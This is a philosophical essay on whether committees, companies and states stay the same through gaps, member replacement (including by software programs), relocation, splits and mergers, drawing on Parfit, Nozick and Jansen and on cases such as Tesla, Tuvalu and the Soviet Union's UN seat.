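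If the town council founded the loan committee and keeps a register of its committees, the loan committee is like a company, and the council's decision to restore it should probably settle whether it is the same committee. If five friends founded it privately, there is no register, and the committee is more like Poland in 1918. The members' announcement that they are the old committee will then count for little unless the borrower and others have reason to accept it.

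## Transfer: moving a collective agent to new members, a new medium or a new place

Many of the organisations that returned after a gap also returned with different people, so it is hard to tell whether the gap or the new people posed the greater threat to their identity. A transfer without a pause avoids this difficulty. Suppose the loan committee meets every month without fail, but its substrate changes in one of three ways:

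- New occupants take over the roles, as when F replaces E.
- The members adopt a new medium, as when they stop meeting and vote by post.
- The committee moves to a new place, as when it leaves the town hall for an office across the river.

A collective agent can change its members, medium or place separately, although these changes often happen together. For example, if computer programs replaced the members of a committee, they would have little need to meet around a table.

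### A new place or a new medium

A group seems to survive a move across the river, but it is not obvious what moves. Fine suggests that only some of the things that make up a group determine where it is. All Souls College is where its building is, so it stays in Oxford when its fellows go to Corsica. A sports team goes wherever its players go. An academic department could follow either its building or its members, and an organisation like the Red Cross may not be located anywhere.

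The loan committee would survive a move across the river. It may move with its members, as a team does, or it may be like the Red Cross, in which case the members and their filing cabinets move but the committee itself does not. A move is more likely to end a group whose purpose ties it to a place. If everyone in Mill Lane moved to a new estate ten miles away, they probably could not take the Mill Lane Residents' Association with them, though they could start another association there.

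Changes of medium are often just as harmless. In the spring of 2020 the British House of Commons let its members speak by video link and, for a few weeks, vote from home. Nobody suggested that the chamber had been replaced by a different one. Delaware's corporation statute lets directors hold a board meeting by conference call, as long as they can all hear one another.

The condition that the directors can hear one another preserves a relation between the members, since each can answer what any other has said. When the loan committee posts a voting sheet from member to member, E sees four votes before voting and A sees none, and nobody hears an argument that might change their mind. So moving from a meeting to a postal vote also changes who can influence whom, which is a change of structure. Under Lasagni's test, either medium will do if the charter requires only that the members vote, but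 a charter that requires them to deliberate together may rule out the post.

### The case for surviving a change of members

A structure is a pattern of roles, and different occupants can fill the same roles. In Lasagni's words, structures "can be multiply realized". If two chess players lose a wooden bishop, they can put a bottle top on its square and continue the same game, because the rules govern how the piece moves, not what it is made of. Jansen gives the example of the Italian national football team, which won the World Cup in 1934 and won it for the fourth time in 2006, although nobody played in both years.

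The same goes for a group's attitudes. If a group's judgement depends on its members' whole sets of judgements, as List and Pettit hold, many different combinations of those sets can produce the same group judgement. Each of the loan committee's five members can accept both conditions for a loan, only the first, only the second or neither. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, and both conditions pass in 256 of them.

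The original members realised the decision to lend in one of those 256 ways, with four of the five against the loan. Suppose five newcomers take their seats and each accepts both conditions. The committee's judgements stay the same, although all five members now favour the loan. A single newcomer can also reverse the decision. If F takes E's seat on the original committee and accepts only that the borrower can repay, the other condition fails by three votes to two. It would be natural to say the committee had changed its mind, which it could do only if it were still the same committee.

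The new members might not be people. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that robots and other artificial systems can meet the same conditions for agency as groups do. He suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, since a company is a goal-directed agent that people have constructed. If so, the loan committee was never a biological agent, and replacing its members with programs wouldn't change the basic kind of agent it is.

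List also compares Dennett's test for agency with Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. Under a similar test, the programs would do the committee's job well enough if a borrower reading its letters could not tell whether people or programs were deciding his case.

But the neighbouring town's copy of the committee could pass this test too. Multiple realisation shows that a change of members needn't destroy a structure or alter a judgement, so it removes one reason for thinking that the committee must end. To identify which later group is the committee, we still need some further link, such as an orderly handover of the seats.

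### What a role can demand of its occupant

Not everything can fill every role. Lasagni quotes the philosopher Kathrin Koslicki, who distinguishes between a structure's constraints on what type of object can occupy each position and its constraints on how the occupants must be arranged. A bottle top can serve as a bishop in chess, for example, but a puddle can't, because players couldn't move it diagonally.

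Some roles are open to only one particular person, like the singer's in Florence and the Machine, but more often a role is open only to a certain kind of member. On Ritchie's view, as Lasagni describes it, organised groups differ from other social structures, such as markets, because only individuals or other groups occupy their positions. On this view, a program can sit on the committee only if it counts as an individual in the relevant sense. A calculator doesn't, but a program that assesses borrowers, plans its inquiries and answers objections might. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, announcing a July 2025 workshop in Oxford, lists it as a question for discussion.

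Delaware law requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. If a Delaware corporation gave a program a seat on its board, the seat would therefore be legally vacant, however well the program made decisions. The program would only be software that the other directors consulted.

#### Jansen's bearers and statuses

Jansen offers what looks like a more general reason why new members make a new group. In simple cases, he thinks, a social thing exists because people give a status to some bearer. A piece of paper is the bearer of the status of being money. Either the bearer or the status can change, and he considers all four combinations:

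| | Same status | New status |
|---|---|---|
| Same bearer | No change | The same thing, altered. A committee takes on another duty. |
| New bearer | A different thing. Somebody else becomes president. | A different thing |

When the presidency passes to another person, the country has a new president, and when two countries move their border, they have a new border. By the same reasoning, if being the loan committee is a status that A, B, C, D and E hold together, giving that status to five other people creates a new committee.

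Yet Jansen also holds that groups such as the Italian team and the House of Lords can survive a complete change of members. He doesn't explain how this fits with the table, and it doesn't fit if a group's members are its bearer.

One way to reconcile the two claims is to deny that the members are the bearer. Jansen thinks some social things, such as a contract without a document, have no bearer. A founding act could create a committee the way spoken promises create a contract. In his conclusion, Jansen writes that social things last as long as their constitutive elements do, and he mentions the bearer with the qualification "if there is any". His view therefore allows this reply, although he doesn't apply it to groups himself.

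On this reading, the table applies to the members one at a time. When F replaces E, membership passes to a new bearer, so there is a new member. The committee stays the same because it had no bearer to lose. The example of the president supports this, because a new president takes up an existing presidency, and the committee corresponds to the presidency rather than the president.

The reply works best for groups that somebody founded. It is less convincing for five friends who have fallen into the habit of climbing together on Sundays. If five other people started climbing at the same rocks, nobody would call them the same group. Jansen also accepts that real disputes can arise when an informal group exchanges members. For such groups, the members may be the bearer.

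### Replacing the committee with software

Suppose the town puts a program in E's seat. The program reads each application, judges the two conditions and sends its votes to the secretary. A year later a second program replaces D, and programs go on replacing members until A, the last human, retires. The town buys each program from a different supplier, and the programs often disagree. This matters because if one program cast all five votes, the committee would have only one member and would no longer be a collective agent.

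The town could instead replace all five members in one night. The table shows what the main accounts imply if the charter allows programs to hold seats.

| Account | One program | Three programs | Five, one a year | Five overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members, if the committee just is its members | A new committee | A third new committee | A fifth new committee | A new committee |
| Structure | The same | The same | The same | The same, if no seat is ever empty or the structure allows vacancies |
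| Form and matter (Fine) | The same, if its principle picks out the mixed line-up | As for one program | As for one program | As for one program |
| History (Rust) | The same, if the program took the seat by the rules | As for one program | As for one program | The same, if the rules allow it |
| Stages (Wilhelm), using similarity | Very probably a counterpart of the original | Uncertain | Perhaps not a counterpart of the original | As for five, one a year |

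The condition about empty seats is there because Ritchie's *What are groups?* requires every place in a structure to be filled. This gives a structuralist a reason to care how quickly members are replaced. If they are replaced one at a time, it is easier to ensure that nobody leaves before a replacement is ready.

The stage theorist's verdict depends on whether counterparts must resemble each other directly. The final committee of programs resembles the original equally by either route, so if only direct resemblance counts, the slow route is no better than the fast one. If a chain of resembling stages is enough, the slow route preserves the committee, but the fast one may not.

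For Rust, the speed of the change matters less than the procedure. Gradual replacement can give the original members less say over their successors. Suppose the committee fills its own vacancies, and the member who leaves has no vote on the replacement. Four people choose the first program, three people and one program choose the second, and so on until A retires and four programs choose the fifth. If the town had replaced everybody at once, the five people could have chosen all five replacements before they left. So if the committee survives because it controls its own changes, gradual replacement is not always better.

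One clear advantage of gradual replacement is that newcomers can learn the habits that most committees have but nobody writes down. The loan committee might always give a borrower a second chance after a bereavement, and a newcomer who sits beside four experienced members for a year will notice this. Five programs that arrive overnight have only the minute book, so they could follow the charter perfectly and still treat borrowers quite differently. Losing its habits probably doesn't end a formal committee, since committees of people forget theirs too. It would be much more serious for a family or a theatre company, which may have little else to hold it together.

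This assumes that the charter allows programs to be members. Suppose instead that it reserves the seats for residents of the town, nobody amends it, and the quorum is still three. The first program is then not a member, so E's seat is empty and the secretary is wrong to count the program's vote. After the second replacement, A, B and C can still make valid decisions, but the third leaves only A and B, who are too few for a quorum. On Ritchie's strict account, the committee ended when E left. On Fine's more lenient view, it became unable to act two years later and remains dormant while five programs send letters in its name. In that case, the borrower still has the original committee's promise, and the programs' letters don't bind the committee.

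### When only the members survive, or only the group

The survival of a group and the survival of its members are separate matters, and either can occur without the other:

| | The committee survives | The committee ends |
|---|---|---|
| All the members survive | They go on working, but by post. | They resign, and the town abolishes the committee. |
| None of the members survives | They die one by one, and newcomers take their seats. | A flood kills all five, and the town abolishes the committee. |

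Someone who identifies the committee with its members has to reject two of these four descriptions. On that view, the committee still exists after it is abolished, as long as A, B, C, D and E are alive, even if they live in different towns and never speak to each other. Requiring the members to stay together doesn't fix the view if the National Football League was right that the Browns remained in Cleveland when their players went to Baltimore.

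Sometimes it is unclear whether the members have survived. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines a Teletransporter that records the exact state of all his cells and destroys his body. It sends this information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy of his body out of new matter. The person who wakes up there seems to remember living Parfit's life. Some people think Parfit has travelled to Mars, while others think he has died and been replaced by a mere replica.

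Suppose all five members of the committee are teletransported to Mars and hold their next meeting there. If people survive teletransportation, the committee has the same members in a new place. If teletransportation kills them and creates new people with their memories, the committee has lost all its members at once. The committee could still survive, but the new people would need a right to the seats. If a seat falls vacant when its holder dies and only the town can fill it, they have no such right until the town appoints them.

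The town can therefore protect the borrower without settling the dispute about personal identity, by appointing the people on Mars to the committee. The appointment changes nothing if they are the old members and makes them the new members if they are replicas, so the committee continues in either case. The town could instead abolish the committee while its members were in transit. The committee would then no longer exist, even if the people who arrived were the old members.

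In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) identifies two assumptions behind the view that teletransportation is travel. The first is that a person is distinct from the medium that supports her mental life, and the second is that this medium can be replaced without losing the right psychological relations. Anomaly grants that people may doubt both. The matching assumptions about a committee are much easier to accept. Hardly anyone thinks a committee is the same thing as its members' bodies and its minute book, and Parfit says that a nation is not the same thing as its people or its territory, although its existence just consists in people living together on that territory in certain ways.

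On Parfit's view, the relations that matter include carrying out an earlier intention. Anomaly compares such connections to the strands of a rope. One strand gives some connectedness, but continuity requires many overlapping strands. A committee that promises a loan in March and pays it in June has one strand, and it has others if it keeps to its policies and chases its old debts. In a human committee, these strands run through the members' memories as well as the minutes. After an overnight change to software, they run only through the minutes. A town clerk who finds the promise in a drawer and pays the borrower out of kindness is connected to the committee by a single strand, which is not enough to make him the committee.

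Parfit also imagines operations that replace only some of his cells, in a single step, with exact duplicates. If he survives when the surgeons replace none of his cells and dies when they replace them all, there should be some number at which replacing a few more makes the difference. He finds this hard to believe, and adds that nobody could discover that number, because the person who woke up would always think he was Parfit.

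With five committee members there are only six cases, from no replacements to five, so a sharp line is easier to believe. It might fall at three, since three newcomers can outvote everyone who remains, but taking control of a committee is not the same as ending it. Elections often give a town council a new majority overnight, and the council still has to pay the contractors the old majority hired. The town could also draw a line itself, as no surgeon could for Parfit, by writing into the charter that the committee dissolves if three seats fall vacant on one day. If the town has drawn no line, there may be none to find, which Parfit thinks most of us would readily accept about nations and machines.

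If the Teletransporter left the original members alive, two committees would have a claim to be the one that made the promise, and this would be a problem of branching.

### Companies that change their legal home

Lawyers have had to decide what happens to a company when it moves. In June 2024 the shareholders of Tesla, the car maker, voted to turn it from a Delaware corporation into a Texas one. This moved its legal home, or domicile, which determines the law that governs its internal affairs, but its factories, staff and directors stayed where they were.

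Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas by conversion. Under section 266 of Delaware's corporation statute, a converted company counts as the same entity as before and keeps its debts. A shareholder's earlier lawsuit in Delaware over Elon Musk's pay continued there after the move. Section 265 covers entities that convert into Delaware corporations. When a partnership does so, for instance, the law dates the corporation's existence from the day the partnership began. Its property doesn't change owners, because the statute treats it as one entity throughout.

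Section 390 allows a Delaware company to begin existing under another country's law while continuing to exist under Delaware's. The statute treats the result as a single company.

A company can also move to Texas by setting up an empty company there and merging into it. Under section 259, the old company's separate existence then ends, and the Texas company takes over its property and debts. The same people might work in the same buildings for the same shareholders as they would after a conversion, but their company is now a successor to the original, which a conversion would have preserved.

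This seems to be good evidence that a company's identity is only a matter of paperwork. Even so, the paperwork can make a practical difference. If a company holds a licence that it may not transfer, it could lose the licence in a merger, because a merger might involve a transfer. A conversion does not, at least under Delaware law. A sceptic will reply that legislators have simply attached different consequences to different legal forms. This may not be a strong objection in the case of a company, because legal forms brought it into existence.

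The organised group of people who run the business seems to persist through both the merger and the conversion, because neither requires any change in the group's members, roles or habits. If the legal person and the organised group are two things, a merger can end the legal person and leave the group unchanged. Someone who holds a promise from the company then needs to know which of them made it, and for most contracts it was the legal person.

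Delaware's treatment of the business as a single entity also applies only for the purposes of Delaware law. The US Internal Revenue Service treats the conversion of a partnership into a corporation as involving two entities. For tax purposes, the partnership transfers its assets and debts to the corporation in return for shares, gives the shares to the partners and then winds itself up. No fact about the business explains this difference. Each office has chosen the description that suits its work, just as two countries may have different rules about when a resident has left.

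### Companies with no human members

A conversion changes a company's domicile or form and usually leaves people in charge of it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing law would let a company go on without any people at all. His proposal uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of American business whose owners the law calls members:

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
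2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She gives the company whatever the program needs, such as money and computers.
4. She resigns, and the company has no members left.

LLC statutes usually dissolve a company that has no members. The model statute that Bayern discusses does so after ninety days. He argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the drafters left it off their list of rules that an agreement cannot change. He suggests that, if this fails, two LLCs could become each other's only member, so that neither is ever without one.

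Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in 2018 that Bayern was right about the law and that the result would be dangerous. He expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime, where having no human controller to arrest is an advantage. He also thought governments would find it hard to stop them, because a company can move to a more welcoming jurisdiction. Conversion adds to this worry, because a company that one state is about to prohibit could become a company of another state and keep everything it owned.

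Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, replied that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes in Bayern's way, because the legislators who passed them assumed people would be behind every company. Delaware's LLC statute is also less favorable to the plan, because a company that loses its last member dissolves unless somebody acts within a set period to continue it with a new member. The plan with two companies technically avoids this rule, but a judge who thought it a trick might disregard the arrangement.

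If Bayern's plan works, the company keeps its register entry, property and debts after its founder resigns. By the standards that apply to other companies, it is the same company. It is less clear that it is still a collective agent. "Member" in an LLC statute means an owner, and a program can run the company without owning any of it. If several programs make the decisions together and each is an agent, the company is still a collective agent with members in the philosophical sense. If one program makes every decision, the company may have persisted as a legal person and as an agent but stopped being a collective one.

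### States that prepare to lose their territory

Estonia has prepared to carry on from abroad. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of its most important databases on servers in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. The copies include the land register, the population register and the official text of its laws. As with an ordinary embassy, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission. Estonia particularly needs these copies because it publishes its laws only electronically. It had already tried running its official gazette and its president's website on Microsoft's servers to see whether services could continue if the country lost its own computers.

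The data embassy is a copy of the minute book on a very large scale. If Estonia were occupied again, its officials abroad would know who its citizens were and who owned each field, which would put them in a far better position than the Baltic diplomats of 1940. But the copies would not be the state, just as Jansen's bank statement is not his money. Somebody with the authority to act for Estonia would still have to use the records. The servers preserve the state's ability to resume its work, but its claim to be the same state would rest on other things, including whether foreign governments continued to recognise it.

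Tuvalu is a Pacific state of nine low-lying islands and about eleven thousand people. The sea may make much of it uninhabitable within this century, perhaps permanently. Its new constitution, in force since October 2023, declares that the state will remain in perpetuity even if climate change or another cause destroys its physical territory.

On Jansen's view, a group's claims about its past fail if nobody else goes along with them. By the same reasoning, Tuvalu presumably can't make its claim about its future true just by declaring it. The claim already has some acceptance, since Australia recognised in a treaty that came into force in 2024 that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite rising seas.

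International lawyers usually expect a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of these elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". This supports distinguishing what a state needs to begin from what it needs to continue, a distinction that also helped the Baltic states.

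The opinion is not binding, and "not necessarily" leaves open the possibility that some states end when they lose their territory. The Court also addressed the loss of one element of statehood, and Tuvalu might lose two. If its people settle in Australia, New Zealand and Fiji and their grandchildren become citizens there, it will lack a permanent population in the ordinary sense as well as territory.

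Fine's account of countries shows how it could make sense for a country to survive without land. He takes a country to be a structured whole that includes a political state and an area of land, which is how France can both belong to the United Nations and have a temperate climate. If the land is one element in the structure, its place might be able to be empty, as a parent's place is in a single-parent family. Tuvalu could then still belong to the United Nations after losing its land, but statements about its climate would have nothing to be true of. Fine doesn't discuss submerged countries, and one could answer on his behalf that having some land is essential to being a country, just as having at least one parent and one child is essential to being a family.

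Sceptics also have a precedent in the Sovereign Order of Malta, which ruled the island of Malta until Napoleon took it in 1798. The Order still exists, issues passports and has diplomatic relations with more than a hundred states, but hardly anyone regards it as a state. So Tuvalu could cease to be a state and remain numerically the same collective agent, as a person can stop being a landowner and remain the same person. Under its constitution, Tuvalu is to remain a state, but whether it does depends largely on whether other governments go on giving it a vote at the United Nations and respecting its fishing rights.

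Since 2022 Tuvalu has also been building what it calls a digital nation. One part is a detailed three-dimensional scan of the islands, which may be precious to people who have had to leave but can't replace the territory. Another part would let citizens vote, register births and deal with their government online from wherever they live. This would give them a new medium for coordinating, as the post did for the loan committee, and could do much more than the scan to keep Tuvalu going as an agent.

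## Splits, rival successors and questions without an answer

Estonia keeps a second copy of its records so that it can carry on if it loses the first. But if a group can restart from its records, two sets of people can each try to restart it. Suppose the loan committee, K, stopped meeting years ago and E has since died. A and B recruit three neighbours, meet on the north side of the river and resume from the last page of the minute book. That evening, C and D do the same on the south side, with three other neighbours and a photocopy of the book. Each new committee follows the old charter and includes two of the old members. Each tells the borrower that it is the committee that promised him a loan.

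Jansen proves that they cannot both be right, by the same reasoning from symmetry and transitivity that applied when a dispute split the committee. Call the northern committee N and the southern one S. If N = K and S = K, then N = S, but they are two committees. Jansen concludes that a group cannot have more than one re-establishment at the same time, though it can have several in succession. If A and B had revived the committee for a year and given up, and C and D had revived it five years later, both pairs could have revived K.

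The proof leaves open whether K is N, S or neither.

### Which committee made the promise?

One response is that K is neither N nor S. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sets out two rival criteria of personal identity, one based on the brain and the other on psychology, and both require that the continuity not branch. Applied to groups, this means that a later committee is K only if it continues K and nothing else does. N and S both continue K, so neither is K, and K no longer exists but has two successors.

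On this view, A and B cannot tell whether they have revived K without finding out what C and D are doing across the river. If C and D had done nothing, N would have been K. Anyone with a copy of the minute book and a couple of former members could also prevent K's return by setting up a rival.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a less drastic rule in 1981. A later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier thing's closest continuer, meaning it grew out of the earlier thing, is close enough to it, and has no equally close rival. He introduced the idea with a story about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who flee the Nazis. Three of them reach Istanbul and go on meeting there. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead, and they announce that the Vienna Circle lives on in Istanbul. In 1945 they learn that nine other members had reached America and been meeting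 there. Nozick concludes that the group in America is the Vienna Circle and the group in Istanbul was an offshoot.

Nozick's rule also makes a group's identity depend on its rivals, but his story makes this easier to accept, since the philosophers in Istanbul would probably agree that they had been wrong. It is harder to say how to measure closeness. If N had the minute book and one old member, and S had three old members but no records, we would need to know whether the minute book counts for more than two extra members.

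When two committees have equally good claims to be K, Nozick's rule also implies that neither is K. People often defend this verdict by saying that it would be arbitrary for K to be one and not the other. *Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* argues that this reasoning fails, focusing on identical twins and on a brain whose halves are transplanted into different bodies. Perhaps an embryo that divides is one of the resulting twins, although nothing we can observe favours either. This is harder to believe about a committee, because if N were K and S were not, we would expect to find some difference in what people did, wrote down or accepted.

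David Lewis suggested that, when a person divides, there were two people all along who shared the earlier part of their lives. On this view, N and S are like two roads that run together for a few miles before they fork. The two committees need not be identical, and both made the promise. The drawback is that two committees were already in the room when the original five members first met, and this depended on what A, B, C and D would do years later. Lewis replied that we don't always count by identity. Someone counting the roads she must cross would count the shared stretch as one.

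Stage theorists say there was only one committee in the room at the start, a momentary one, and that both N and S have it as an earlier counterpart. Wilhelm's *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups* defends a version of this view on which a group is simply several individuals at a time. Jansen's proof doesn't apply, because one stage can have two later counterparts that are not counterparts of each other. But, as before, this means the relation between the stages is not numerical identity.

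| Response | Only N restarts | N and S have equal claims | N's claim is better, but S's is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branching | N is K | Neither is K | Neither is K |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | N is K | Neither is K | N is K |
| Overlap (Lewis) | N is K | Both existed from the start | Both existed from the start |
| Stages | N's stages are counterparts of K's | So are S's | So are S's, if they are close enough |

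### Do splits favour stage theory?

August Faller, another philosopher, argues that groups give a special reason to accept stage theory. People don't divide, so supporters of a theory of persistence that handles division badly can dismiss the problem as unrealistic. Faller argues that they can't dismiss it for groups, because groups do split and merge. He also finds it implausible that two groups were in the same place before a split. This counts against overlap, and against any theory on which two enduring groups were there from the beginning.

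Groups do split. *From Fault Line to Group Fission* (2006), a social psychology paper, notes that researchers have also called such events schisms, factions, exits and breakaways. But the puzzle about N and S arises only when two later groups both have a good claim to be the original, and many real splits don't produce two such groups. In 1843 roughly a third of the ministers of the Church of Scotland walked out and founded the Free Church. Those who left considered themselves the true Church of Scotland, but the majority kept the name, the buildings and the legal position. Other splits leave no claimant. Hanschmann thinks that the duo Simon & Garfunkel ceases to exist if either of them leaves, so if they part, neither solo singer has a claim to be the duo.

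Evenly balanced splits are therefore rarer than splits in general. But Faller needs only some real cases, and a theory of groups should be able to describe them.

His claim about places is less secure, because two groups can share all their members and a table, as the loan and library committees did. Faller could reply that those committees have different charters and records, whereas before a split only their futures distinguish N from S. That does make it seem extravagant to say that N and S overlapped before the split.

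But someone who believes that groups endure can say that K, rather than N and S, was in the room, and that K ended when it split. Both later committees would still share K's history. This explains, without appealing to stages, why both halves of a divided church tell the same story about its founders. She may have to give up the idea that each half literally is the old church, but the stage theorist gives this up too.

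In *Dissertation Summary*, Huls defends endurance against Faller's argument. Huls also argues that perdurance theorists, who think things are spread out in time, must either accept a group that contains you and all the Ancient Egyptians or give up their preferred way of dealing with vagueness about when parts make up a whole. A perdurance theorist might answer that you and the Egyptians make up an object but not a social group. She would then need to say what makes something a group, and a vague answer would bring back the problem she wanted to avoid. The difficulty seems more serious for Lewis's view of overlapping committees than for the stage view, since Lewis needs the wholes that the stages make up.

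### Mergers

Jansen's proof also works in reverse, when two groups merge. Suppose the loan committee, L, merges with the neighbouring town's committee, M, to form a joint committee, J. If L = J and M = J, then L = M. But L and M were two committees, so at most one of them can be J.

Company law follows this limit. In Delaware, two corporations can agree to merge into one of them, which survives, or to consolidate into a new corporation, in which case neither survives. The law has no option that lets both continue as the resulting company.

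The company that survives in law may not be the one an ordinary observer would choose. A private company that wants a stock-market listing sometimes arranges for a small listed company to buy it with newly issued shares, which leaves the private company's owners in control of the listed one. Legally, the listed company is the buyer and the one that carries on, but international accounting standards generally require the combined accounts to continue those of the private company if it is the larger business and its owners are now in control.

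AT&T, the American telephone company, went through both a split and a takeover. In 1984 it gave up its local telephone businesses, which became seven separate companies. One of them, later called SBC, bought what remained of AT&T in 2005, made it a subsidiary and took its name. The parent company called AT&T in 2006 was therefore legally one of the seven offshoots. It owned the company that had run the national network in 1983, though someone going by the name would have thought the two were the same.

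### Three states that broke up

Companies that merge can usually agree on which of them survives. When a state breaks up, its parts may disagree about which of them continues it, and other states have to decide whom to deal with.

In December 1991 the leaders of eleven Soviet republics declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. The same day, they supported Russia in continuing the Soviet Union's membership of the United Nations, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, then informed the UN, and Russia took the seat without a vote or a new application. International lawyers usually call Russia the continuing state and the other republics successors, although the Baltic states claim to be neither.

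If the declaration was literally true, Russia continued the membership of a state that no longer existed. One could say that the Soviet Union lost its other republics and changed its name and constitution, so that only the old federation ended, or that Russia was a different state that everybody agreed to treat as the old member.

Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics, and by the spring of 1992 four had declared independence. The remaining two, Serbia and Montenegro, formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and claimed that it was the same state as the old federation. The four that had left insisted that all the parts were equal successors. In September 1992 the Security Council said that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and that the new one could not automatically continue its membership in the United Nations. The Federal Republic maintained its claim for eight years, then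 applied as a new member and joined in November 2000.

Czechoslovakia dissolved peacefully at the end of 1992. Neither half claimed to be the old state, and both joined the UN as new members in January 1993.

| Claimant | Share of the old population | What it claimed | What the other parts wanted | Result at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About half | To continue the Soviet Union's membership | Most supported it | It kept the seat |
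| Federal Republic of Yugoslavia | A little under half | To be the same state | They opposed it | It joined as a new member |
| Czech Republic | About two thirds | To be a successor | The same | It joined as a new member |

These outcomes don't fit a simple version of Nozick's rule. By population, the Czech Republic was closer to its predecessor than Russia was, but it was not treated as the same state because it didn't ask to be. Closeness still had some influence. Russia had about three quarters of the Soviet Union's land and most of its nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine other governments giving the seat to Moldova. But the agreement of the other republics seems to explain much of the difference between Russia and Yugoslavia. Anger at Serbia's part in the Bosnian war, which has nothing to do with identity, probably explains some of it too.

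Somebody had to take the Soviet seat, although the underlying facts were a matter of degree. Parfit, in *Later selves and moral principles*, says that the survival of a nation just involves continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. When these weaken, as they did in the Norman Conquest, it may be unclear whether the nation has survived. He writes that the identity of nations over time is "only in its logic 'all-or-nothing'", and that in its nature it has degrees. He also thinks that we can describe Russian history more accurately by dividing it into the Empire and the Soviet Union. A historian can therefore add a third period after 1991 without contradicting the diplomats who let Russia keep the Soviet seat.

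Sometimes the diplomats don't have a definite answer either. After September 1992, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia could not take part in the General Assembly, yet the UN's lawyers said that Yugoslavia's membership had not ended, and its old flag still flew outside UN headquarters. In 2004 the International Court of Justice decided that the Federal Republic had not been a member in 1999, though there may have been no fact about its membership for the Court to discover.

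### Is there always an answer?

Parfit describes a club that meets regularly for several years and then stops. Some years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Parfit asks whether this is the same club or a new one exactly like it.

A rule of the old club about reconvening, a legal fact or the views of the people involved might settle whether this is the same club, but Parfit supposes that there are none. Then, he says, the claim that it is the same club is neither true nor false. The question is empty, and we aren't missing anything, because a club's existence just involves people meeting in certain ways, and we know who met, when, and under what rules. We could decide to call it the same club, but we would only be choosing between two descriptions of the same events.

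Parfit thinks some questions about the identity of clubs are not empty. If two similar clubs exist at once, my belonging to your club really differs from my belonging to the other. Likewise, whether N and S are one committee is not an empty question. If any question here is empty, it is whether N or S is K.

Parfit points out that nations would not exist if existence required a definite answer, in every conceivable case, to whether a thing has survived, because no criterion settles every such case for a nation like France. It seems more reasonable to reject this requirement than to deny that France exists.

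Jansen also thinks that past facts often leave the question open, but he thinks the later group settles it, as the Poles did in his view. A group that instead regards an earlier one as its precursor is not identical to it, because nothing can be its own direct successor, just as nobody can be her own heir. Jansen insists that whether the two groups are the same is a matter of decision even after we have specified the kind of group.

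Jansen's main example is Germany after 1945. He writes that the German Reich ceased to exist and that, after some years of Allied rule, two states took its place, neither of which claimed to be the Reich re-established. West Germany accepted the role of legal successor and treated Nazi crimes as part of its moral inheritance. East Germany presented itself as a new, antifascist state of workers and peasants. Jansen adds that neither state could have shaped its relation to the past this way without the victorious powers' consent.

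He admits that his account is sketchy, and West Germany's constitutional court contradicted part of it. In 1973 the court held that the Reich had survived the collapse of 1945, and that the Federal Republic was the same state as the Reich rather than its successor, although only "partially identical" with it in territory. East Germany's 1949 constitution defined Germany as one indivisible republic, but the East German government later maintained that there were two German states.

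These changes are a problem for the idea that a decision creates identity. If West Germany became the Reich by deciding that it was the Reich, we need to know which decision counted and whether a later court could have reversed it. A realist, who thinks there are facts about identity that a group can get right or wrong, can explain the changes more simply, since people often change their minds about facts.

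The realist can also point to groups that are wrong about their past. In the eighteenth century, some Freemasons claimed that their order descended from the Knights Templar, whom the Pope had suppressed in 1312. Historians have found no good evidence for this. The claim would still have been false even if every Freemason had voted for it and every government in Europe had accepted it.

Jansen answers that some kinds of group must meet further conditions, such as ties of kinship for a family, and that a group has a choice only where both options are faithful to its history. But then the group's decision matters only where the facts leave two options open.

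His own proof also shows that a decision can fail even there. Suppose N and S each vote unanimously that they are K. The votes cannot both succeed, so at least one committee has decided that it is K when it is not. Jansen would use recognition by others to settle which. If the town recognises N while the borrower and the bank recognise S, there may be nothing left to settle it, which would make the question empty in Parfit's sense.

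Parfit's and Jansen's views are closer than they first appear. Parfit stipulates that the people in his club would give no answer, which suggests that their answer could have made a difference. If the members open their first new meeting by voting to reconvene the old club, that vote is one of the facts about how they held the meeting. A vote ten years later looks much more like a choice about how to describe what happened, and so does the verdict of a philosopher who was never a member.

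### Does it matter which one is the original?

Parfit thinks that identity may not be what we should care about, even when there is a true answer about it. In one version of his Teletransporter story, the machine makes a replica of him on Mars but leaves him on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. He can talk to his replica on a screen, so they are two people. The replica loves Parfit's wife, will look after his children and can finish his book. Parfit holds that psychological connection and continuity, whatever their cause, are what matter in survival, so dying while his replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival.

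The philosopher Richard Swinburne objects that such continuity has no value in itself. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, replies that continuity seems trivial only when compared with some deeper fact about identity. If there is no deeper fact, continuity may be the most important thing there is. He compares continuity to the moon, which looks faint while the sun is up but can dominate the sky at night.

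Hardly anybody believes in a deeper fact about committees, so Parfit's conclusion might be easier to accept about committees than about people. If a founder of the loan committee wanted people in the town to be able to borrow money, she has little reason to grieve when it splits, because two committees now carry on its work. She would be no happier if N were the same committee as K and S had never met.

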